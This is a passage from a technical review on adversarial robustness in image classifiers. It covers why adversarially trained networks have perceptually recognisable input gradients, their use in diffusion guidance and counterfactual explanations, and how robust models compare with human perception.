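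For example, suppose a network matched the class-average targets perfectly at every input, so that the gradient of each class score always pointed at the class average $r_t$. The score would depend only on the distance to $r_t$, rising as the distance fell. If this relationship were the same for every class, the network would choose the class with the nearest average. An $L_2$ perturbation of length 0.5 changes each distance by at most 0.5, so it could not change the answer unless the distances to the two nearest averages differed by 1 or less. Such a classifier is robust on most images because it depends on large distances, whether or not its gradients mean anything to a person.

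A real network matches the targets only roughly, and only at the training images. But one arbitrary photograph per class worked about as well as the class average (46.63% and 47.25%). A useful control would replace each $r_t$ with a picture unrelated to the class. If the network became just as robust, resemblance to the target class could not be the cause of the robustness.

For the diffusion targets, the question turns on noise. Let $\tilde x$ be a copy of a picture $x$ with random noise added. Bayes' rule gives

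$$\nabla \log p(y \mid \tilde x) = \nabla \log p(\tilde x \mid y) - \nabla \log p(\tilde x),$$

and a diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a standard result about denoising turns this into

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid \tilde x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x, y] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x]}{\sigma^2}.$$

The target is therefore the difference between two guesses at the clean picture, one that uses the class and one that doesn't. With very little noise the two guesses are nearly the same, and with too much they have little to do with the original picture. Ganz and colleagues chose an intermediate noise level and assumed that the gradient for the noisy copy would also suit the clean picture.

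The left-hand side is the gradient of the best possible classifier for noisy pictures, and noise makes brittle patterns less useful. Suppose a brittle pattern averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.02, while a robust pattern averages 2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 2. If both are normally distributed and independent, the best classifier weights each in proportion to its average divided by its variance. On clean pictures, the weights are 250 for the brittle pattern and 0.5 for the robust one. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to each variance, which changes the weights to about 0.40 and 0.47. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 can reverse the clean-picture classifier's answer on a typical picture, but not the noisy-picture classifier's.

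So the diffusion targets probably carried some robustness, even though they were made without adversarial training. *DiffAug* (2023) supports this, finding that classifying pictures after adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model gives both robustness and recognisable gradients. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) suggests that noise doesn't fully explain the robustness. During adversarial training, making a classifier's internal activations resemble those of a diffusion model reduced the size of its input gradients. Using the activations of an ordinary classifier trained on equally noisy pictures made the network less robust. That experiment matched activations instead of gradients, so it doesn't test the targets directly.

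Image edges avoid much of this difficulty, because they come from the picture itself and need neither a class representative nor a diffusion model. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* trained networks so that the gradient of the correct class's score lined up with the edges. These networks reached 60% of the robustness of the best adversarial training. The paper presents this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. However, aligning the gradient of the loss, or only the gradient's absolute size, with the edges did not give good results, which is hard to explain if any resemblance to the picture is enough for robustness.

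It is also unclear whether a network can be robust without having recognisable gradients. Several methods make a network more robust by penalising the length of its input gradient, whatever its direction. Ganz and colleagues write that none of these methods produces aligned gradients, but Tsipras and colleagues cite 2018 work by Ross and Doshi-Velez in which the same kind of penalty made gradients more recognisable for digits and characters. The reverse test therefore shows that constraining gradients can make a network robust without training on adversarial examples, but it remains open whether the constraint works because people can recognise the resulting gradients.

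### Guiding image generators

A diffusion model can use a classifier to steer its output towards a chosen class by adding the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for that class to its update at each denoising step. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) argue that a standard classifier gives poor guidance, citing Srinivas and Fleuret's proof that its gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding a ripple of amplitude 0.001 and wavelength 0.0001 to a class score would hardly ever change a prediction, but it would add slopes of up to about 63. Adversarial training rules out such ripples because the attack follows the gradients, so the loss depends on them.

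The classifier guiding generation has to work on images at every stage between pure noise and a finished picture, so Kawar and colleagues trained a new robust classifier on noisy ImageNet images instead of using an existing one. They attacked each image with up to seven PGD steps, stopping as soon as the classifier got it wrong. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

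| Guidance | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Standard classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The robust guide gives more realistic but less varied images, and the overall gain is small. This may be partly because the standard guide was also trained on noisy images, which by itself makes gradients somewhat more recognisable. In a survey of 200 pairs of images, 40.4% of the 5,018 answers favoured the robust guide and 32.4% favoured the standard one. In the remaining answers, respondents saw no difference.

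*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) measured how much a classifier's gradient changes from one denoising step to the next, relative to the change in the image. The gradient changed abruptly for a non-robust classifier and gradually for a robust one. Robust classifiers still guide newer generators. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (November 2026) trains its guiding classifier with PGD for the same reasons Kawar and colleagues gave.

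### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is an altered picture that shows what would have to be different for a classifier to assign another label. Finding one is the same optimisation problem as finding an adversarial example, because both require a small change that produces a chosen label. Which of the two results depends on how "small" is measured. If the measure allows faint changes across the whole picture, the result is usually an adversarial example that explains nothing to a person.

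Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, measure the change with the activations of a robust network, although the classifier they want to explain is a standard one. To explain why a classifier labels a picture "cat" and not "dog", they start with a real picture of a dog and use an image generator to make a path of pictures $x_0, \dots, x_T$ from the cat to the dog. They then adjust the path to lower

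$$E = \frac{T}{2} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \sum_k w_k \lVert h_k(x_{i+1}) - h_k(x_i) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $h_k$ gives the robust network's activations in layer $k$ and $w_k$ corrects for the size of the layer. This favours a gradual change in features that the robust network recognises. Finally, they let the end of the path move back towards the cat for as long as the classifier still answers "dog".

On a dataset of animal faces, the resulting pictures had an FID of 8.3, compared with 12.7 for the best of four earlier methods. With a version of FID based on a robust network, the figures were 9.1 and 28.3. That version favours the new method, which relies on robust features, but ordinary FID does not. The new method changed the classifier's answer in 95% of cases, compared with 92% to 98% for the others.

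These scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from the robust network, because the method also differs from the earlier ones in starting with a real picture of the target class. Comparing paths between pairs of pictures isolates the robust network's effect better. When Zaher and colleagues kept the generator but replaced the robust network's activations with a standard network's, the paths showed fading, shifts in lighting and sudden changes of class. With the robust activations, the pictures changed smoothly from one animal to the other.

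## Why resisting perturbations makes gradients recognisable

Adversarial training rewards a model only for correct answers on perturbed images, and its objective has no term for what an input gradient should look like. Most explanations of why the gradients still become recognisable start from a result in calculus that links resistance to perturbations with the size of the gradient.

### The first-order argument

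Close to a picture $x$, the loss is approximately linear, so a small perturbation $\delta$ changes it by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$. The worst perturbation within the budget therefore gives

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x L\rVert_* .$$

The dual norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the $L_2$ norm for an $L_2$ attacker and the $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute entries) for an $L_\infty$ attacker, as in Goh's formula for linear features. If all 3,072 entries of a gradient have size 0.01, an $L_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.96, and an $L_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.5 raises it by about 0.28.

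*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this approximation to show that training on equal parts ordinary and perturbed pictures amounts to adding a penalty of $\varepsilon/2$ times the dual norm. For $L_2$ attacks, this is close to double backpropagation, a 1991 method that penalises the gradient's length. The approximation can fail for larger budgets, but in the paper's experiments it closely predicted the damage from attacks, and the penalty also protected networks against attacks with many steps.

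The penalty grows with the network's sensitivity to its input. A simple example is a linear score $w^\top x$ trained with the loss $-y\,w^\top x$ against an $L_\infty$ attacker. If a pixel averages $m$ in one class and $-m$ in the other, one more unit of positive weight on it lowers the ordinary loss by $m$ and raises the penalty by $\varepsilon$, so the extra weight helps only if $m$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. For a pixel unrelated to the label, $m$ is zero, so any weight on it raises the penalty without lowering the ordinary loss.

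Networks start with a lot of this sensitivity. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that before training, with random weights, the $L_1$ norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of input values, almost regardless of architecture. A 224-by-224 photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so an untrained network for the photographs is about seven times as sensitive to perturbations within the same $L_\infty$ budget. This dependence on image size persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, although strong regularisation weakened it.

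The penalty limits the gradient's size but not its pattern, so a network could have small gradients that still look like noise. The gradients become recognisable only if the patterns that reduce the loss by more than they add to the penalty are ones that people can see, and that depends on the data.

### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues study this dependence in a model with two classes, each a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input follows $\mathcal{N}(y\mu, \Sigma)$, so the clouds are centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and share the covariance $\Sigma$. The learner estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood and classifies by the sign of the score $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, whose gradient with respect to the input is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, each coordinate of the mean is divided by that coordinate's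 variance, so coordinates that vary little get a lot of weight.

Their first theorem traces the classifier's fragility to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The classifier in effect measures in standard deviations of the data, while the attacker's limit is in plain $L_2$ length. In the theorem the attacker pays a price for longer perturbations, set by a constant $C$, and the increase in loss is proportional to

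$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\Sigma - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d .$$

For a given total variance, this is smallest when all coordinates have equal variance. With $C = 200$, variances of 1 and 0.01 give 3.01, while two variances of 0.505 give 0.04.

Robust training learns the correct mean but replaces the covariance with a blend of the data's geometry and the attacker's:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2} .$$

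Here $1/\lambda$ grows with the perturbation budget. When $1/\lambda$ is zero, the formula gives $\Sigma$. As it increases, the identity matrix $I$ contributes more, and the classifier behaves as if the coordinates had more similar variances. The theorem covers budgets up to a limit that depends on the data. It leads to a third theorem, which states that the largest possible angle between the gradient and the line joining the class means is smaller for the robust classifier.

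Suppose $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The second, narrow coordinate averages 0.2 or −0.2, depending on the label, but its standard deviation is 0.1, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. The first, wide coordinate's sign matches 84.1% of the time. Shifting the narrow coordinate by 0.2 against the label reduces its accuracy to 50%, which is chance.

The standard gradient is $(1/1,\ 0.2/0.01) = (1, 20)$, which points almost entirely along the narrow coordinate. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the robust variances are about 1.19 and 0.137, and the gradient becomes $(0.84, 1.46)$. This value of $\lambda$ corresponds to perturbations with a root-mean-square length of about 0.285, which is the $L_2$ budget used for the accuracies under attack below.

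| | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle between gradient and line joining the classes | 76° | 49° |
| Accuracy, no attack | 98.7% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy, $L_2$ budget 0.285 | 37.5% | 77.8% |

For the least favourable mean, the same two covariances give angles of 79° and 53°.

The attacker in this model is slightly odd because it makes each example less typical of its own class instead of pushing it towards the other class, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. The linear classifier with the lowest possible error under an $L_2$ attack of size 0.285 has a gradient only about 31° from the line joining the classes.

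A more serious limitation of the model is that its gradient has the same direction at every input. For dog and cat photographs, the line joining the classes would be the difference between two blurred average images, whereas a robust network's gradient follows the outline of the particular dog in the photograph. The model explains why robust training turns gradients away from brittle directions, but not why they follow the outlines of individual objects.

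Hayes (2020) gives another reason for caution in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, showing that a linear classifier can learn Gaussian data under almost any training budget, even one that moves most examples past the centre of the other class. Suppose a coordinate averages 1, the budget is 1.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. On average, a positive weight falls by 0.25 at each step and a negative one rises by 1.25, so the weight is positive about five steps in six, and any positive weight classifies well. With a budget 20 times the class average, the linear classifier reached 84.06% test accuracy, close to the best possible 84.13%. But a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 127/255 never did better than the 10% expected from guessing.

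Hayes uses much larger perturbation budgets than in the worked case, and his comparison changes the classifier as well as the data. His result therefore doesn't refute the geometric argument, but it shows that adversarial training can succeed on Gaussian data for reasons that don't apply to images.

### Resemblance to the picture itself

A different argument explains why the gradient might depend on the particular photograph. For a linear classifier that uses the sign of $z^\top x$, the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is

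$$\frac{|z^\top x|}{\lVert z\rVert} = \lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\theta| ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the picture and the gradient $z$. A picture of length 14 whose cosine with the gradient is 0.01 lies 0.14 from the boundary. If the cosine is 0.1, the distance is 1.4. For pictures of a given length, being more robust and having a gradient that looks more like the picture are then the same thing.

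Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, prove a similar result for networks with ReLU activations and no bias terms, using a linear approximation of the distance and the difference between two class scores. Bias terms weaken the connection. When they trained networks with gradient penalties of different strengths, the median alignment between gradient and image rose with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. They acknowledge that shifting all the pixel values by a constant changes their alignment measure, though it wouldn't change what a person recognises.

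In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) consider data so sparse that a network can fit each training example independently of the others. If the slope and offset of the network's local linear approximation are limited in size, the network with the lowest training loss has gradients at each training example that are multiples of that example. Among local linear approximations that are not nearly flat, this one also has the greatest distance to the boundary. In effect, the network stores each training example as a template and responds most strongly to inputs that match it.

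In their experiments, this alignment weakened with more data augmentation on a subset of MNIST and strengthened in larger networks trained on a fixed amount of CIFAR-10. But the theorem covers only training examples, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients on training and test images differed strikingly in size. The theorem also predicts that the gradient will copy the whole picture, including any background unrelated to the label.

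### Changes off the data manifold

Most small changes to a photograph produce an image that no camera would record. From any real image, a few directions of change lead to other plausible images, such as one with warmer light or one where a dog's head has turned slightly. These directions form the tangent space of the data manifold, and perturbations at right angles to it are off-manifold.

Ordinary training can leave a network sensitive to off-manifold changes. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves this for data confined to a linear subspace and finds that the gradient perpendicular to the subspace is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. This happens because each training step changes the first layer's weights only by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the random starting weights perpendicular to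 the subspace never changes.

Random starting weights can't be the whole explanation for real networks. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) tracked how much of the gradient lay in the tangent space while a network learned handwritten digits. The share rose quickly in the first steps and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training with $L_2$ perturbations prevented the decline.

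Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, had earlier measured how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold. They passed the examples through a generative network that can produce only realistic images and recorded how much each one changed. Examples made for adversarially trained networks changed less than those made for standard ones, and stronger attacks during training reduced the change further. Kim and colleagues conjecture that a standard network's boundary tilts along directions in which the data vary little, much as the gradient $(1, 20)$ does in the Gaussian example, and that adversarial training removes the tilt.

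They also checked whether the gradients identify pixels that matter for classification, since some methods produce sharp pictures by partly reconstructing the input, regardless of the network's output. They deleted the pixels with the largest gradients from every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new network on what remained. In general, the stronger the attack used in training, the better the original network's gradients identified important pixels.

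Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, turn the manifold idea into definitions. Let $f$ be one output of the network, $P$ the projection onto the tangent space at $x$, $u$ a small random noise vector and $u_{\text{off}}$ its off-manifold part. A network is relatively robust off the manifold if the first ratio below is small, and its gradient is aligned with the manifold if the second is small:

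$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}, \qquad \frac{\lVert\nabla f - P\,\nabla f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2} .$$

They prove that the two ratios become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. A gradient with a component of length 3 along the manifold and 4 off it has a ratio of 16/25, or 0.64. They estimate a tangent space of 128 dimensions out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so a gradient pointing in a random direction would have a ratio of about 0.96.

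The theorem is close to an identity, because for tiny perturbations the change in $f$ is the gradient multiplied by the perturbation. It doesn't explain why adversarial training makes the ratio small. A small ratio also doesn't make a network robust, since multiplying $f$ by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged.

The explanation comes from the first-order penalty. For a squared $L_2$ penalty, the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient contribute separately:

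$$\lambda\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 = \lambda\lVert\nabla^{\text{on}} f\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\nabla^{\text{off}} f\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The training pictures all lie on the manifold, so a network can reduce its off-manifold sensitivity without making them harder to classify, whereas reducing its on-manifold sensitivity makes it harder to tell a dog from a cat. Training should therefore remove off-manifold sensitivity first, even though the penalty applies equally to all directions. Srinivas and colleagues show this exactly for linear models, but they present it as a hypothesis for deep networks and list the missing proof as a limitation.

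*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) concludes that most of the robustness guarantee from standard randomised smoothing, which adds equal noise in every direction, applies to off-manifold directions. Shaping the noise to match the variation among similar images gave stronger guarantees against realistic changes.

### The best possible classifier and the score

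A gradient can point along the manifold without being recognisable, since some adversarial examples, as Zaher and colleagues note, lie on the manifold themselves. Srinivas and colleagues therefore base a narrower claim on the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true distribution of images in every class and so makes the fewest possible errors.

The gradient of this classifier depends on scores. The score of a distribution is $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, the direction in which a picture becomes more probable fastest. (This use of "score" is separate from a network's class scores.) Diffusion models learn to estimate it. If the classes are equally common, the Bayes-optimal classifier satisfies

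$$\nabla_x\log p(y=i\mid x) = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid i) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid j) .$$

The gradient is the score for class $i$ minus a weighted average of the scores for all classes. If dogs and cats appear on the same kinds of lawn, the grass contributes equally to every score and cancels out. This leaves the part of the picture that carries information about the label, which Srinivas and colleagues call the signal. They propose that gradients look recognisable exactly when they lie along the manifold of the signal.

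This appears to contradict the two-Gaussian model. In that model, the standard classifier is already Bayes-optimal, but its gradient, $(1, 20)$, is misaligned. The narrow coordinate predicts the label, so it counts as signal, yet an attacker can easily reverse it. If photographs contain useful non-robust features, as the mislabelling experiments suggest, the best classifier for clean photographs would use them too.

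Noise makes brittle patterns less useful, as it did for Ganz and colleagues' diffusion targets, and so largely removes the conflict. A Bayes-optimal classifier has no defined behaviour away from the manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues define it on slightly perturbed data. In the Gaussian example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 brings the best classifier's gradient to about 33° from the line joining the classes. It is therefore plausible that robust models resemble the Bayes-optimal classifier for noisy pictures, but it doesn't follow that they resemble the best classifier for clean ones.

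### The energy-based reading

A classifier can also be read as an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to probable inputs and high energy to improbable ones. This reading, known as JEM, treats each logit $z_k(x)$ as the logarithm of the joint probability of picture $x$ and class $k$, up to a constant. The softmax probabilities then follow from Bayes' rule, the energy of a picture is $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$, and the gradient $\nabla_x z_k$ is the score function for class $k$. Following this gradient would lead towards more typical pictures of the class, which would explain how a robust classifier can generate images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) connects this with adversarial training by treating adversarial examples as improbable inputs that should have high energy.

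Ordinary training doesn't force the class scores to have this meaning. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla g$ to each score's gradient. Adversarial training with cross-entropy doesn't rule this out either, because its loss also depends only on the probabilities, and so constrains only the differences between class scores. The energy-based reading is therefore a good reason to compare a robust network's gradients with the scores from a diffusion model, but experiments have to test whether they match.

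### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues made this comparison with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 using three methods, each at many strengths: a gradient penalty, random noise, and adversarial training with $L_2$ perturbations. They measured how much random on-manifold and off-manifold changes of the same size affected the output of each network. They then compared each network's gradients with a diffusion model's scores using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on another network's activations.

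All three methods gave the same sequence. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As robust training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant, and the gradients resembled the scores more closely. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients resembled the scores less.

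| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Mostly noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | High | Still good | Closest to the scores |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Poor | Less like the scores |

Resemblance also rose and then fell in adversarially trained networks for 64-by-64 ImageNet pictures. For full-size ImageNet, the researchers used existing robust models, and the more robust ones resembled the scores more closely.

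The peak is good evidence that robustness alone doesn't determine how recognisable gradients are, but the experiment can't fully justify the name "Bayes-aligned". No one has the true Bayes-optimal gradients for photographs, and the researchers chose the noise level for the diffusion model's scores to make those scores look as good as possible. Because they chose it before the comparison, the comparison is a fair test of visual quality, but it doesn't show how closely the networks approach the best classifier.

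Ganz and colleagues had written that penalising the length of the gradient does not produce aligned gradients. In these gradient-penalty experiments it did, at moderate strengths, so studies that tried only weak or very strong penalties could have missed the effect.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

Srinivas and colleagues tested whether robust gradients resemble the whole picture or only the parts relevant to the label. They used MNIST images with the letter "A" placed at random above or below the digit. The letter was always the same, so it carried no information about the digit. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and compared the effects on a network's output. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

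This favours the signal account over the idea that gradients copy the picture. But a fixed letter is unusually easy to ignore, and photographs rarely separate so cleanly into parts that help predict the label and parts that don't. With many varied classes, even the background may help predict the label, and then the best classifier's gradient would include it.

The accounts also differ on what happens to gradients as robustness increases. Etmann and colleagues' argument predicts a steady rise in resemblance to the picture, and the Gaussian formula predicts a steady turn towards the line joining the classes. The manifold account predicts a decline once training starts to remove on-manifold sensitivity, as happened on CIFAR-10. Etmann and colleagues compared gradients with the picture, while Srinivas and colleagues compared them with scores, so their results don't directly conflict. A better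 test would measure both quantities on the same networks, up to the point where accuracy collapses. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* found that more robust models generally had more recognisable gradients, which fits every account if none of the models was excessively robust.

Another test is to align gradients with the manifold directly. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) proposes adding a term to the training loss that turns input gradients towards an estimated tangent space. The equivalence theorem implies that networks trained this way should become relatively robust to tiny off-manifold changes. Their robustness to ordinary attacks would also depend on the size of the networks' gradients, so measuring both kinds of robustness would separate the effect of gradient direction from that of gradient size.

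The Gaussian model and the Bayes-optimal account differ most clearly on a pattern that is faint, predictive and part of every real image. Robust training should discard such a pattern, whereas the best classifier for clean images would keep it. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which could be because the network discards such patterns or because it generalises less well. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding a known faint pattern to each class and checking whether it appears in the gradients of standard and robust networks.

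## How close robust models come to human perception

A recognisable gradient describes a model's behaviour only close to one picture. A model and a person could respond to the same small changes to that picture and still disagree about pictures less similar to it, or about how large a change turns a dog into a cat. Researchers therefore need other tests, mostly with human viewers, to find out whether robust models see as people do.

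### Current robust accuracy

Even the best robust models fail on many perturbations of a size that rarely changes a person's answer. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack. Its top CIFAR-10 entry in April 2026 was a WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a version of Swin-L, a vision transformer. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the unmodified Swin-L on a sample of 1,000 images.

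| Model | Dataset and $L_\infty$ budget | No attack | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

For about one CIFAR-10 image in five, then, an attack within the budget can turn the top model's correct answer into a wrong one.

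MeanSparse is an extra step that flattens small variations in a trained network's activations. It seems to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points, to 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. The attack replaced the step with a smooth approximation to obtain usable gradients.

Robust models are also still less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared leaderboard models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the leaderboard models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, and 8.5 points on ImageNet. These averages include models from 2018 and 2019, so the gap is probably smaller for the newest ones.

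### Inputs that a network is sure about

Robust accuracy measures only what happens near real photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied every possible input that a network confidently assigns to a class $c$:

$$\{\, x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \,\}.$$

They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and use gradient ascent to increase $\log p(c \mid x)$, keeping all colour values between 0 and 1. They stop once $p(c \mid x)$ passes 0.9.

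They then estimate how many dimensions the samples span. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second estimate, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 exceeded 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs.

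Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because a network's set for a class has nearly as many dimensions as the space of images. If the "cat" set nearly fills that space, every picture of a dog is close to it. In a simplified model, where the set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a random position, the expected squared distance from a random point to the set includes a term $(D-d)/6$, where $D$ is the dimension of the image space. For CIFAR-10, where $D$ is 3,072, this term is about 510 if $d$ is 10 and only 2 if $d$ is 3,060.

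Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy went with fewer dimensions. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250, about 25 times that of photographs. Even for robust networks, most samples looked like noise. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the recognisable examples came from the classes with the lowest ratios: horse (140), dog (133) and deer (80). In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, every class had a ratio above 1,390 and no sample was recognisable.

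These dimensions depend heavily on how the researchers drew the samples. Uniform noise already varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A tiny change to the noise is enough to make a standard network label it "cat" with confidence, so its samples stay close to their starting points and keep nearly all of that variation. The figure of 3,060 therefore largely reflects how little the noise had to change. In the strict mathematical sense, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for any of these networks, robust or not, because a small enough change to any image in it leaves the probability above 0.9.

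The fixed threshold also complicates comparisons between networks. Robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, so the 0.9 threshold excludes many real photographs. Halving a network's class scores would leave its predictions and robust accuracy unchanged. With two classes, however, the gap between the original scores would then have to be 4.4 instead of 2.2 for the probability to reach 0.9, so the search would have to move farther from the noise. Some of the apparent fall in dimension could therefore come from lower confidence.

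The noise-like samples are evidence of a mismatch between the models and human perception, regardless of how one measures the samples' dimension. Santurkar and colleagues obtained recognisable pictures from a robust classifier, but they started from noise that already had the rough colours of the class. Starting from uniform noise is a harder test, which even the robust networks fail for most classes.

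Salvatore and colleagues also argue that non-robust features can't explain why the whole set shrinks in robust networks, but the shrinkage is compatible with the feature account. A network that doesn't respond to faint patterns needs larger changes before it confidently classifies noise as a cat, and those changes would leave less of the original variation.

### Small perturbations that influence people

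People can sometimes guess how a network will label a strange image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports that people's guesses reliably agreed with the network's labels on images ranging from television static to altered photographs. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) disputes this, reporting that agreement fell almost to chance when the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers. Both studies mostly used plainly odd images, so they don't show whether people respond to the faint perturbations of a typical attack.

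In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this with pairs of nearly identical pictures. In one experiment, they took a photograph, for instance of an omelette, and perturbed one copy towards "cat" and another towards "truck". Participants could look for as long as they liked before choosing the more cat-like picture or, in other trials, the more truck-like one.

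The 389 participants chose the picture that the attack had pushed towards the named class slightly more often than chance. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255, they chose it 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The human bias grew with the budget. Over all four budgets (2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255), its 95% confidence interval was 5 to 7 percentage points above chance.

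Participants gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on the question, so they can't simply have been choosing the more distorted one. In a separate experiment, the alternative picture contained the same perturbation flipped left to right, which preserved its size and overall statistics but not its match with the photograph. People still preferred the unflipped version when asked which looked more like the target class.

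A two-point effect is easy to exaggerate. When participants classified a single perturbed picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. In the paired design, the visible content does not help them choose, so a very weak influence can decide the answer. That influence could come from the leakage that Goh found. People might be responding to a slight change in a robust feature, not to brittle patterns that only networks had been thought to use.

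When participants compared perturbations from a vision transformer with those from a convolutional network, they chose the transformer's 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, and differences in edge strength weakly predicted participants' choices (correlation 0.16).

"Imperceptible" is too strong for perturbations at these budgets. They usually don't change what people say the picture shows, and people may dismiss them as noise, but they can still influence comparisons.

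### Changing what people see

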